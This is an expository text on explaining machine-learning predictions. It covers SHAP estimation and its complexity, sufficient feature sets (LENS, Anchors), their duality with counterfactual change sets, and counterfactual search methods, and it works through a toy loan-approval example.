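1. Sample sets of features and estimate v(T) for each, filling in the missing features from background data.
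2. Fit a linear formula in which the scores of the features in T add up to v(T) − v(∅).
3. Force all the scores together to sum to the full gap.

KernelSHAP gives a set T the weight (m − 1) / [C(m, |T|) · |T| · (m − |T|)], where C(m, |T|) is the number of sets of that size. With ten features, a set of one or nine features has 70 times the weight of a set of five. LIME gives most weight to inputs that keep nearly all of the instance's values, while KernelSHAP gives inputs that keep hardly any the same weight as those that keep nearly all. With three features, all the weights are 1/3, and fitting the first applicant's six intermediate sets again gives −5/24, −2/24 and −2/24.

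Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, measured KernelSHAP's error on eight datasets, using tree models whose exact scores they could compute. They allowed ten evaluations of the value function per feature. Excluding one tiny dataset, where this was enough to cover every set of features, the optimised version in the SHAP library had a mean squared error between 0.3% and 2.3% of the squared size of the scores, or a typical error of roughly 5% to 15% of their overall size. This is accurate enough to identify a dominant feature but may not be enough to rank two features with similar scores.

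Their own variant, Leverage SHAP, samples every set size equally often and had about half the error on average. It also has a guarantee on the quality of the fit when the number of evaluations grows only slightly faster than the number of features. Newer estimators have even lower error. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) reports errors up to 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and up to 11 times lower than those of the most popular method based on sampling orders.

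TreeSHAP doesn't need to sample feature sets because it uses the structure of the decision tree. It has two main variants. Background SHAP fills in missing features from an explicit dataset, while path-dependent SHAP needs no such dataset. According to *QuadraSHAP* (2026), the path-dependent algorithm follows the instance's branch wherever the tree tests a feature in T, and otherwise averages the branches, weighted by their probabilities. Those probabilities come from the share of training examples that went down each branch.

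According to Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, the path-dependent variant is the most widely used because it is so efficient, but it can explain equivalent trees differently. For example, two trees might both approve exactly the applicants in the higher tax band, but one tests only the tax band, while the other tests income first and then the tax band on both branches. Suppose half of applicants have a high income, and 80% of those are in the higher band, compared with 20% of the rest. For an applicant with a high income in the higher band, income scores 0 with the first tree and 0.15 with the second.

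Speed is becoming less of a constraint on computing SHAP values for tree models. Wettenstein and colleagues' algorithm ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on ordinary processors across 12 benchmarks, and XGBoost, a popular library for such models, has merged their code.

### Where exact computation is feasible

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) that when features are independent, computing SHAP scores is as hard as computing the model's average output, up to a polynomial factor. The scores sum to the prediction minus the average output, a property called efficiency, so subtracting their sum from the prediction gives the average. To compute the scores from averages, they calculated the average output under several sets of feature probabilities and solved linear equations for the scores.

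A model's average output is easy to compute for linear regression and decision trees. For logistic regression and neural networks with sigmoid units, computing it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers in use, so SHAP scores can be hard to compute even for a simple model.

The choice of value function also affects how hard the scores are to compute. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) compared the variants in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. If the baseline is a dataset, marginal scores can be computed in polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees and tree ensembles that predict a number. Conditional scores for the same models are NP-hard to compute, so no efficient exact algorithm is known. For neural networks and tree ensembles that classify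 by voting, scores are hard to compute even against a single baseline input.

These results are for the worst case, and SHAP can be easier to compute for restricted models. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) found that SHAP is efficient to compute for neural networks with binary weights when both the width and the sparsity of the network are fixed, but not when only the depth is fixed.

### The case for SHAP

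The main argument for SHAP is that its scores are the only ones that satisfy all four conditions for a given value function. Anyone who proposes a different division therefore has to reject at least one condition. This is an advantage over LIME, whose kernel width has no comparable justification.

The theorem concerns the game, not the model. In the tax example, income is a dummy in the model but not in the conditional game, so it gets a score without violating Shapley's conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi partly address this limitation. They proved that, for a single baseline input and under minor technical assumptions, Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy a list of conditions on the model itself, including dummy, symmetry, linearity and a requirement that changing units, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change the scores. The user still has to choose the baseline, but can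 state and defend that choice.

The conditions are also useful for auditing and debugging. A feature that the model ignores always has a marginal score of zero, so if an exact marginal score for an applicant's sex is non-zero, the model uses sex somewhere. A zero score doesn't show that the model ignores sex, because contributions of opposite signs can cancel. Because of efficiency, an engineer can add up scores across related features, or across a month of wrong predictions, and the totals will account for the whole gap between the predictions and the baseline. Additivity means that the scores for a large ensemble are the sums of the scores for its trees.

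This kind of audit is less reliable if the model's owner wants to deceive the auditor. Kumar and colleagues report that Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations look fair. This might worry a regulator, though an engineer debugging their own model has little reason for concern.

SHAP's users and developers remain confident in it. Wettenstein and colleagues call Shapley values a standard tool for tree ensembles, and list applications in finance, medicine, ecology, disaster prediction and law enforcement. Musco and Witter claim more cautiously that the values offer "at least a partial, principled explanation" of a prediction. Kumar and colleagues would restrict them to narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. I think a bank is in such a setting if it has fixed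 its baseline and wants to know why its model scored an applicant below average. Even Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula in their proposed replacement and change only the value function, which they build from logic.

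## Sufficiency: which feature values guarantee the prediction

Létoffé and colleagues build their value function on the second question about a refusal: which of the applicant's values are enough to guarantee it? A set of features T is sufficient for an instance x if, for every input z in the feature space,

z agrees with x on T ⟹ f(z) = f(x)

A set of features is sufficient if fixing its members at the instance's values keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other features take. For models that predict a number, Létoffé and colleagues count the prediction as unchanged if it stays within a chosen distance of the original.

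The set of all features is always sufficient, because only the instance itself matches the instance on every feature. A minimal sufficient set, which stops being sufficient if any feature is removed, is more useful. Adding features to a sufficient set never breaks the guarantee, because any input that matches the instance on the larger set also matches it on the smaller one. One can therefore check that a set is minimal by removing each feature on its own and testing whether the rest are still sufficient.

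According to *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024), Shih and colleagues introduced these minimal sets as prime-implicant explanations, and later researchers have called them abductive explanations or sufficient reasons.

The lender's table showed that the first applicant's minimal sufficient sets are {I} and {S, G}. The second applicant's only one is {I}. The first applicant's SHAP scores for savings and the guarantor add up to −4/24, which is smaller in magnitude than income's −5/24, but the two features together guarantee the refusal, just as income alone does.

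### Sufficiency as a probability

A set that keeps the prediction for 999 inputs out of 1,000 is not sufficient under this definition. A softer measure is the probability of sufficiency, which is the share of inputs agreeing with the instance on T that get the same prediction. Like a SHAP score, it depends on the distribution that supplies the other values. With the eight rows of the lender's table equally likely, the probabilities are:

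| Features fixed | First applicant (0,0,0) | Second applicant (0,0,1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| I | 1 | 1 |
| S | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| G | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| I and S | 1 | 1 |
| I and G | 1 | 1 |
| S and G | 1 | 1/2 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Fixing more features can lower this probability, unless the features already fixed guarantee the prediction exactly. The lender refuses 3/4 of the rows without savings, but only 1/2 of those with a guarantor. With a threshold of 0.7, {S} would be sufficient for the second applicant, but the larger set {S, G} would not. For this reason, *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* also defines super-sufficient sets, which remain sufficient whichever features are added.

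### What SHAP has to do with sufficiency

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, proved that SHAP's value function is a probability of sufficiency when the model's output is yes or no. SHAP's v(T) is an average of the model's outputs, so if every output is 0 or 1, v(T) is the share of inputs with output 1. If 1 means approval, this is the share that keep the prediction for an approved applicant. For a refused applicant, that share is 1 − v(T), which reverses the signs of the SHAP scores without changing their size. The result holds for both marginal and conditional filling-in, as long as v(T) and the probability of sufficiency use the same one.

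A Shapley value is therefore the average amount a feature adds to the sufficiency of a random set of the other features. The set is equally likely to have any size from 0 to m − 1, and all sets of the same size are equally likely. For the first applicant, income raises the probability of refusal by 3/8 at size 0, by 1/4 at size 1 and by 0 at size 2, where {S, G} already guarantees refusal. Income's SHAP score is the average of these three changes, with the opposite sign.

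The sufficient sets are those with a probability of 1 in the table, but the average doesn't preserve that information. A third applicant has a high income, savings and a guarantor, and gets the loan. The same calculation gives 11/24 for income and 2/24 each for savings and the guarantor. Savings and the guarantor have the same scores as they did for the first applicant, but this time they don't guarantee the loan together, because the lender refuses low-income applicants who have both. Income doesn't guarantee it alone either, although it accounts for 11/15 of the gap between the prediction and the average. This applicant's minimal sufficient sets are {I, S} and {I, G}.

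The link to sufficiency weakens if the model outputs a probability or another number. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* calls a set of features ε-sufficient if fixing their values keeps the average output within ε of the instance's output. Suppose an applicant scores 0.5, and among other people with the same income, half score 0 and half score 1. Their average is 0.5, so income is sufficient by this definition even for a very small ε, although nobody else with that income scores near 0.5.

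### Searching for sufficient sets with LENS

Watson and colleagues also give a procedure, LENS, that searches for the sets directly. The user supplies the model, a distribution of inputs, a list of candidate conditions, an order of preference among them and a threshold τ. In the simplest case each candidate is a set of features held at the instance's values, and the user prefers a smaller set to any larger one that contains it. LENS then does the following:

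1. Draw a sample of inputs and record the model's predictions.
2. Go through the candidates from most to least preferred, skipping any that contain a set already on the accepted list.
3. Estimate each remaining candidate's probability of sufficiency, and accept it if a statistical test indicates that the probability is above τ.
4. Report the accepted sets, along with the share of inputs with this prediction to which at least one of them applies.

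For the first applicant, we use the exact probabilities from the table and require a probability of 1. The empty set fails with a probability of 5/8, {I} passes, and {S} and {G} each fail with 3/4. LENS skips {I, S} and {I, G} because they contain {I}, then accepts {S, G}. Together, the two accepted sets apply to all five refused rows, whereas {I} alone applies to four.

Which sets count as sufficient depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.7, each feature is sufficient by itself. At 0.6, even the empty set is sufficient because the lender refuses 5/8 of all rows, so the explanation of the refusal contains no feature values.

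Watson and colleagues prove that LENS finds all the minimal sets and nothing else when the probabilities are exact. When the probabilities are estimated from a sample, no other method with the same false positive rate finds more of these sets. However, LENS has to consider every set of features, which means 1,024 sets for ten features and more than a billion for 30. To explain a spam filter, Watson and colleagues reduced each email to about ten parts, such as the sender, the subject line and the first sentence.

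They consider this restriction an advantage because people struggle to keep more than about seven things in mind. That's a reasonable argument for short explanations, but it doesn't help a bank whose model has 30 inputs that nobody can sensibly merge.

### Anchors

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), a better-known method from the inventors of LIME, explains a prediction with an if-then rule that the instance satisfies. If a model classifies the review "This movie is not bad" as positive, the rule might be that any review containing "not" and "bad" gets a positive prediction. For a model that predicts which loans will go bad, one of the paper's rules is that the model predicts a bad loan if the credit score is 649 or less.

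The second rule uses a range, which is more useful than an exact value because a guarantee for people who earn exactly £31,400 wouldn't cover somebody who earns £31,401.

Two quantities describe a rule:

- Precision is the share of altered inputs satisfying the rule that keep the instance's prediction. Watson and colleagues show that this is again a probability of sufficiency.
- Coverage is the share of all altered inputs that satisfy the rule.

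Anchors searches for the rule with the greatest coverage among those with a precision of at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. In the lender's table, "low income" and "no savings and no guarantor" both have a precision of 1, but the first has a coverage of 1/2 and the second only 1/4. Anchors would therefore give the first applicant the income rule and omit the second.

How Anchors alters an input depends on the kind of data. In a table, it keeps the values that the rule mentions and copies the rest from a single other row. In a text, it replaces words outside the rule with similar words that are the same part of speech.

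For a black-box model, the only practical way to find a rule's precision is to try altered inputs, and there are far too many rules to test them all thoroughly. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each rule is a machine, and each play is one altered input, which pays 1 if the model repeats its prediction and 0 otherwise. The search goes like this:

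1. Start from the empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Extend the current rules by one more condition that the instance satisfies.
3. Sample altered inputs for the most promising rules and for those rivals that might still turn out to be better. Stop when no rival could be better by more than a small tolerance.
4. Keep the ten best rules. If the confidence interval for a rule's precision lies wholly above τ, the rule is an anchor.
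5. Repeat from step 2, dropping any rule with less coverage than the best anchor so far, because further conditions can only reduce coverage. When no rules remain, return the anchor with the greatest coverage.

Coverage can take a lot of computation for text. *A Sea of Words* (2022) points out that the default implementation instead minimises the number of words in the rule, since shorter rules tend to apply more widely.

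One of these rules predicts re-arrest for unmarried black men with one to five prior convictions whose crime wasn't against property. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the model would be unfair if a court used it for bail decisions. Another rule concerns a system that answers questions about a photograph of a dog. The system answered "dog" to nearly any question containing the word "What", including one about a toenail in a flowchart.

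On three tabular datasets with three models each, the rules' average precision on held-out data ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, near or above the target. Their average coverage ranged from 1.1% to 28.6%, so a typical rule did not apply to most other cases.

### How often the rules hold

A method can meet a precision target on average and still miss it on individual inputs. Watson and colleagues ran Anchors on 100 inputs from a German credit dataset with a precision target of 0.9, and it missed the target on 14 of them. LENS met it on all 100. This result is weaker evidence against Anchors than it looks, because the default setting they used allows a 10% chance of missing the target. Even if the true failure rate were exactly 10%, about one experiment in eight would produce 14 or more failures. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter setting might eliminate the difference, but expect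 most users to keep the default.

*Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) reports a larger shortfall for Anchors on a model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 5s. The target precision was 0.95, but the average for one group of images was only about 0.66. The test drew its images from a learned distribution of realistic digits, whereas Anchors had estimated precision on images it altered itself. A rule that meets its target on one set of images can therefore fall well short on another.

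The replacement values also affect which words are enough to guarantee the prediction. One model correctly classified the fragment "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" as negative, and Anchors gave a rule with six of the fragment's seven words. LENS replaced words with a single neutral token and found that either "choose" or "even" alone was enough.

A rule can also meet its precision target without being informative. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) reports anchors with an average of 0.19 features on a credit-card dataset and 0.16 on handwritten digits. Because each rule has a whole number of conditions, at least four fifths of the anchors on each dataset must have been empty, with no conditions at all. The lender example has the same problem at a threshold of 0.6. If a model gives nearly every altered input the same prediction, the empty rule is precise enough to meet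 the target.

Researchers who work with logic-based explanations have applied a stricter test, using an automated reasoning program to check whether an anchor's features are sufficient over the whole feature space (*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, 2023). *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) reports such checks on models made of many decision trees. On most datasets, heuristic explanations were inadequate for the vast majority of instances. In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025), fewer than 20% of anchors passed on each benchmark.

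An anchor only has to hold with high probability, so a correctly computed anchor can still fail an exact test, where a single exception among millions of inputs counts as failure. But Ribeiro and colleagues describe an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other features "do not matter". A user who takes that literally will be wrong in most of these cases.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could be. For decision trees, rules with a precision of exactly 1 are always informative, but rules with lower precision are not if the tree can be arbitrarily deep, because such a tree can have any number of tiny exceptions.

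Imperfect rules can contradict each other too. Two exact guarantees of different predictions never apply to the same input, because the model would have to predict both. Ribeiro and colleagues thought that conflicts between anchors were possible but unlikely. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) repeated the original experiments with three datasets and four models, and found conflicts in all twelve combinations. Between 0.25% and 9.38% of the pairs of rules with different predictions could apply to the same input. The check excluded only logically inconsistent inputs, such as a length that is both 17 and above 30, so some of these conflicts may concern inputs that no real person would have.

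### Many sets, and very large ones

Exact guarantees avoid these failures, but they have other problems, including the number of minimal sufficient sets, which can be enormous for a single prediction. For example, suppose a model approves anyone who passes at least ten of twenty checks, and an applicant passes all twenty. Any ten passes guarantee approval and no nine do, so there are 184,756 minimal sets, too many for anyone to read. If the baseline treats the checks alike, SHAP gives twenty equal scores, which convey much better that the checks are interchangeable but don't show that ten passes are enough.

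Reporting only one sufficient set can mislead when there are several. The first applicant might learn that low income guaranteed the refusal, but not that having neither savings nor a guarantor also guaranteed it. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* calls such a set sufficient but not necessary, because the features outside it still matter.

*Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a less obvious example. A decision tree has four features, each 0 or 1, and tests feature 1 first. If feature 1 is 0, the tree predicts 1 whenever feature 2 or feature 4 is 1. If feature 1 is 1, it predicts the value of feature 3. For the instance (0,0,1,1), the tree tests features 1, 2 and 4 and predicts 1. The minimal sufficient sets are {1, 4} and {3, 4}, so feature 3 is in one of them even though the tree never tested it for this instance, while feature 2 was tested and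 is in neither.

Minimal sets can also be very large. If a model approves only people who pass all twenty checks, an approved applicant's only sufficient set contains all twenty. Instances close to a decision boundary often have this problem. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model gave a person a 57% probability of earning over $50,000. Almost any change would have reversed the prediction, and the anchor needed nine of twelve possible conditions. They suggest that a LIME explanation may be preferable in such a case, as long as the user doesn't apply it too widely.

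Some models give no prediction for low-confidence inputs, and *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* found that on most datasets these inputs had larger explanations than inputs that received a prediction. To guarantee that a model gives no prediction, the fixed feature values must keep its output between two thresholds instead of on one side of a single threshold.

### Which inputs should count

An exact guarantee must hold for all inputs, including impossible ones, so it also holds for every realistic input. But feature values that guarantee the prediction for every real person may fail to qualify only because the prediction changes for an impossible input.

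Suppose another lender approves anyone with at least two of a high income, savings and a guarantor, and that nobody with a low income ever has both savings and a guarantor. In practice, low income then guarantees refusal. But this lender would approve the row (0,1,1), so {I} isn't sufficient over the whole feature space, and the first applicant's minimal sets are {I, S}, {I, G} and {S, G}. Without that row, which never occurs, they would be {I} and {S, G}, so including it lengthens the applicant's shortest explanation from one feature to two.

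The usual replies to this objection all restrict the guarantee to a smaller collection of inputs, and each one gives something up.

One option is to write down which inputs are possible. Siala and colleagues do this with a logical formula, which can rule out, for example, an unemployed person with a salary above $50,000. The guarantee then covers only inputs that satisfy the formula. This requires knowing the constraints, and Siala and colleagues note that a user may miss some.

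Constraints can also make a feature sufficient when the model ignores it. In the earlier tax example, the model ignored income, but a high income and the higher tax band always went together. Over the whole feature space, only the tax band guarantees approval, but once the constraint excludes impossible combinations, a high income guarantees it too. Deciding whether to apply the constraint is the same choice as deciding between marginal and conditional SHAP scores. An auditor who wants to know which inputs the model uses should keep the impossible combinations, whereas an applicant probably has no reason to care about them.

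Another option is to learn from data how likely each input is. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* looks for features that keep the prediction with high probability under a learned distribution, so nobody has to list constraints, and unrealistic inputs have little effect. These features no longer guarantee the prediction, and the estimated probability is only as accurate as the learned distribution. Even rare exceptions may matter, since a rule that fails for one applicant in 1,000 will be false for about 1,000 of a lender's million applicants.

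We can also test sufficiency only on inputs close to the instance. Marques-Silva lists such distance-restricted explanations among recent developments in the field. With the original lender, suppose we allow changes to at most one of the first applicant's features. No single change brings approval, so the empty set is sufficient and explains nothing. If we allow two changes, the minimal sets are {I} and {S, G} again. The user has to choose a distance, much as a LIME user has to choose a kernel width, and the guarantee doesn't cover inputs farther away than that.

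The last reply is to count only inputs in a recorded sample, such as the training data. Létoffé and colleagues present this as a rigorous alternative to Anchors, and the method needs no access to the model's internals. But a small sample makes guarantees too easy to get. An example from Marques-Silva has four yes/no features and a sample of seven inputs, including the instance (1,1,1,1). The minimal sufficient sets for that instance are {1} and {2, 4}. The second set is sufficient only because no other input in the sample has a 1 for both features 2 and 4, so the guarantee covers only the instance. This would happen often with continuous features, since a person's exact income may be unique in the data.

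A larger sample helps, and Marques-Silva points out that there is no limit on how often one can query the model. Each new input can only remove guarantees, so the sufficient sets gradually approach those for the whole feature space. But if the new inputs are random combinations of values, they will include the impossible combinations that the sample was supposed to exclude.

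## Counterfactual change: which alterations would change the prediction

Knowing which values guarantee a refusal doesn't tell an applicant how to get approved. For that, they need to know which features would have to change. A set of features Y is a change set for an instance x if there is an input z in the feature space such that

z agrees with x outside Y, and f(z) ≠ f(x)

A set of features Y is a change set for an input if altering only features in Y can change the model's prediction. Létoffé and colleagues call such a set a weak contrastive explanation, and drop the word "weak" if the set is minimal, meaning that removing any feature leaves a set that is no longer a change set. The set of all features is always a change set, because the model doesn't give every input the same prediction. Adding features to a change set always produces another change set, since the extra features can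 keep their old values.

A set of feature changes is minimal if no smaller part of it would change the prediction. It need not be the smallest set that would, since a set of three changes can be minimal even if altering a fourth feature alone would also change the prediction.

A counterfactual example is a concrete altered input, usually close to the instance, that gets a different prediction. For the bank that refused a loan at an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000, the change set is {income}, and the counterfactual example is the same borrower with an income of £45,000. A borrower who knew only the change set might raise their income to £31,000 and be refused again. The features in which a counterfactual example differs from the instance always form a change set, but that set need not be minimal.

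Each feature in the lender's table has only two possible values, so a minimal change set also determines the new values. For the first applicant, who has none of the three things, the minimal change sets are {I, S} and {I, G}. Row (1,1,1) is also a counterfactual example, but it involves changing more features than necessary. Changing income alone doesn't change the prediction, even though income had the largest SHAP score when all eight rows were equally likely.

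### How the two kinds of set determine each other

Here are both kinds of set for the two refused applicants and for the approved applicant who has all three things:

| Applicant | Decision | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal change sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (0,0,0) | refuse | {I}, {S, G} | {I, S}, {I, G} |
| Second (0,0,1) | refuse | {I} | {I} |
| Third (1,1,1) | approve | {I, S}, {I, G} | {I}, {S, G} |

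In every row, each sufficient set shares a feature with each change set. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each, and it is minimal if removing any feature would stop it from doing so. For the first applicant, the minimal sets of each kind are the minimal hitting sets of the other kind. To hit both {I} and {S, G}, a set must contain I and at least one of S and G. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {I, S} and {I, G}, which are the applicant's minimal change sets. Conversely, the minimal hitting sets of {I, S} and {I, G} are {I} and {S, G}, because I alone hits both, and a set without I needs both S and G.

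The proof for any model is short. Hold the features outside Y at the instance's values. If the prediction can still change, Y is a change set. If it can't, the features outside Y are sufficient. So Y is a change set exactly when the features outside it are not sufficient. From this we get two facts:

- Every sufficient set meets every change set. If a sufficient set T had nothing in common with Y, it would lie wholly outside Y. The features outside Y would then be sufficient as well, because adding features never breaks a guarantee, and Y could not be a change set.
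- Any set H that meets every minimal sufficient set is a change set. No sufficient set fits inside the features outside H, so those features are not sufficient.

The change sets are therefore exactly the hitting sets of the minimal sufficient sets, meaning the sets that contain at least one feature from each of them, and the minimal change sets are the minimal hitting sets. By the same argument, the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal change sets. It follows, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states, that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set if and only if it belongs to some minimal change set.

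In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) derived this result from an older one about broken machines. In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, Reiter (1987) wanted to work out which parts of a device had failed, given a description of how it should behave. One of his examples is a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. For the inputs 1, 0 and 1, the sum digit should be 0 and the carry 1, but the circuit outputs a sum digit of 1 and a carry of 0.

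If the two "exclusive or" gates, X₁ and X₂, both worked, the sum digit would be right, so at least one of them is broken. Similarly, at least one of X₁, the "and" gate A₂ and the "or" gate O₁ is broken, because the carry would be right if all three worked. Reiter calls each such group a conflict set. A diagnosis is a minimal set of parts whose failure would account for the output, and he proved that the diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets for the conflict sets. Here they are {X₁}, {X₂, A₂} and {X₂, O₁}. His published algorithm for listing diagnoses could miss some of them, and Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later corrected it, but the flaw doesn't affect the theorem.

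To apply the theorem to the lender, suppose someone claims that the first applicant was approved. Under the lender's rule, this claim contradicts the applicant's low income, and it also contradicts the combination of no savings and no guarantor. These two conflict sets are also the minimal sufficient sets for refusal. Making the claim true requires changing at least one value from each conflict set, and the values changed form a change set.

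The duality lets us work out all the minimal sets of one kind from a complete list of the other. For example, if changing a single feature changes the prediction, that feature must be in every sufficient set. Ignatiev and colleagues listed all the sets of both kinds for every instance in six datasets, using models made of many decision trees. Minimal change sets averaged 1.4 to 3.6 features, depending on the dataset, and minimal sufficient sets averaged 1.9 to 7.5. The researchers suggest that people may find change sets easier to interpret because they are smaller, although there were usually more of them.

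The duality result covers changes that lead to any other prediction, but not changes that must lead to a specific one. If a lender can approve, refuse or refer a case to a human, some change sets for a refused applicant will lead only to a referral. An applicant who wants approval can restore the duality by treating refusal and referral as a single outcome, "not approved".

### But-for changes, causes and necessity

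People often call a feature in a change set "necessary" for the prediction, or its "cause". These words have several meanings, and the first applicant's low income fits only some of them.

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues take their definitions from Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality, which is about the causes of a particular event. Their worked example is the lender's rule in another form. It approves when 0.4·I + 0.1·S + 0.1·G is at least 0.5, which is true for the same three rows.

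A feature value is a but-for cause of the prediction if changing that value alone changes the prediction, which makes the feature a change set by itself. The third applicant's high income is a but-for cause of the approval, but their savings are not, because the guarantor would have been enough without them. The first applicant's refusal has no but-for cause.

An actual cause is a weaker notion. In the version that Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues use, some feature values are an actual cause of a prediction if:

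1. the instance has those values and gets that prediction;
2. there is some way of setting other features so that the prediction holds with those values and fails with some replacement for them;
3. no smaller part of those values meets the first two conditions.

The third applicant's savings pass this test. Without the guarantor, the lender would approve the applicant with savings and refuse the applicant without them. This seems right, since the savings did support the approval even though the applicant also had a guarantor. The first applicant's low income is also an actual cause of the refusal, because it would have changed the decision for someone with savings.

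As stated, though, the definition is too broad, because it can count a feature value as a cause based on how the model would treat a different applicant. The second applicant has a guarantor and a low income, and their lack of savings is in none of their minimal sets of either kind. It still counts as an actual cause of the refusal, because the definition allows us to set income to high and remove the guarantor, and the decision then depends on savings.

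Necessity across contexts turns the but-for test into a rate. Among the inputs that have a certain feature value and get the same prediction as the instance, it is the share for which changing that value alone would change the prediction. If the eight rows are equally likely, the rates for refusal are:

| Feature value | Refused rows with it | Rows where changing it alone brings approval | Necessity |
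|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| No savings | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| No guarantor | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Has a guarantor | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Low income has by far the highest necessity. But this rate, like LIME's coefficient of 0.75 for income, covers applicants in different positions, and the first applicant is the exception.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* gives "necessary" yet another meaning. A set of features is necessary if letting those features vary, while the others keep the instance's values, brings the model's average output close to its overall average. The lender's overall approval rate is 3/8. If the first applicant's income and savings vary, the rate is 1/4. If only the income varies, it is 0. By this definition, {I, S} is necessary if we tolerate a gap of 1/8, but with no tolerance only the set of all three features is. When an explanation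 calls a feature necessary, readers need to know which of these definitions it uses.

### Searching for counterfactual examples

For a table with eight rows, one can read off the nearest row with a different decision. Real models need a search, and the best-known formulation comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They look for an input x′ that solves

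min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the desired output and d is a distance. The first term penalises an output that misses the target, and the second penalises moving far from the instance. The program solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to the target. It does this from several random starting points because a single search can get stuck.

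The choice of distance measure strongly affects which changes a counterfactual search proposes. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam (LSAT) score. They then searched for the changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. With ordinary squared distance, the search gave students a race of 0.3 or −0.4, although only 0 and 1 were meaningful values. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search proposed an earlier grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. Grade averages have a much smaller range than exam scores, so even unrealistic changes to them added little to the distance.

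To fix this, they divided each feature's change by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature typically varies in the data, and added up the absolute changes instead of their squares. Minimizing this sum tends to leave most features unchanged. One explanation then became "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score".

For both black students in the sample, the counterfactual example also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The examples for the white students did not change race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that when a counterfactual example leaves a feature unchanged, this isn't evidence that the model didn't use it, because the example shows only one of the ways to change the prediction.

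There can be many ways to change a prediction. Suppose an applicant passes five checks under the earlier model, which approves anyone who passes at least ten of twenty. Passing any five of the other fifteen would bring approval, so there are 3,003 minimal sets of changes. They are all the same size, so a program that reports one has picked it more or less arbitrarily. If the applicant can't pass one of the five checks in that set, it doesn't help them, though hundreds of others might.

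DiCE, a program introduced by Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore searches for several examples at once. For k examples c₁ to c_k it minimises

(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · det(K)

The first two terms play the same roles as before, except that yloss no longer affects an example once it is safely past the decision threshold. The last term rewards diversity. K is a table with one row and one column per example, and each entry is 1/(1 + distance between the two examples). For two examples, the determinant of K is 1 minus the square of the off-diagonal entry. It is 0 if the examples are identical, 3/4 if they are at distance 1, and close to 1 if they are far apart. With a suitable weight on diversity, the first applicant should therefore get both (1,1,0) and (1,0,1), instead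 of whichever one a single search happens to reach.

*Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) calls DiCE the de facto standard for producing diverse sets of counterfactual examples. It tests robustness by comparing the examples a method gives for an input with those it gives for a changed version of that input, and reports that its own method is more robust than DiCE on most measures. With a less robust method, two similar applicants are more likely to get quite different advice.

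Both of these searches use gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the input in the direction that most improves the objective. Such a search can stop at a poor solution. According to Vidal and Ferry, it can change the input far more than necessary, or find nothing when a valid example exists. The alternative is to write the model, the distance and any restrictions as an exact optimisation problem and use a general-purpose solver. MACE, for example, uses a logic solver to check whether any counterfactual example exists within a given distance, and narrows the distance by repeated halving. The result is provably the closest example, up to the chosen precision. Vidal helped develop one of these exact methods, so he isn't a neutral judge, but there is little doubt that gradient search can fail. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan say that their own method, DiCE, may not always reach the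 desired class.

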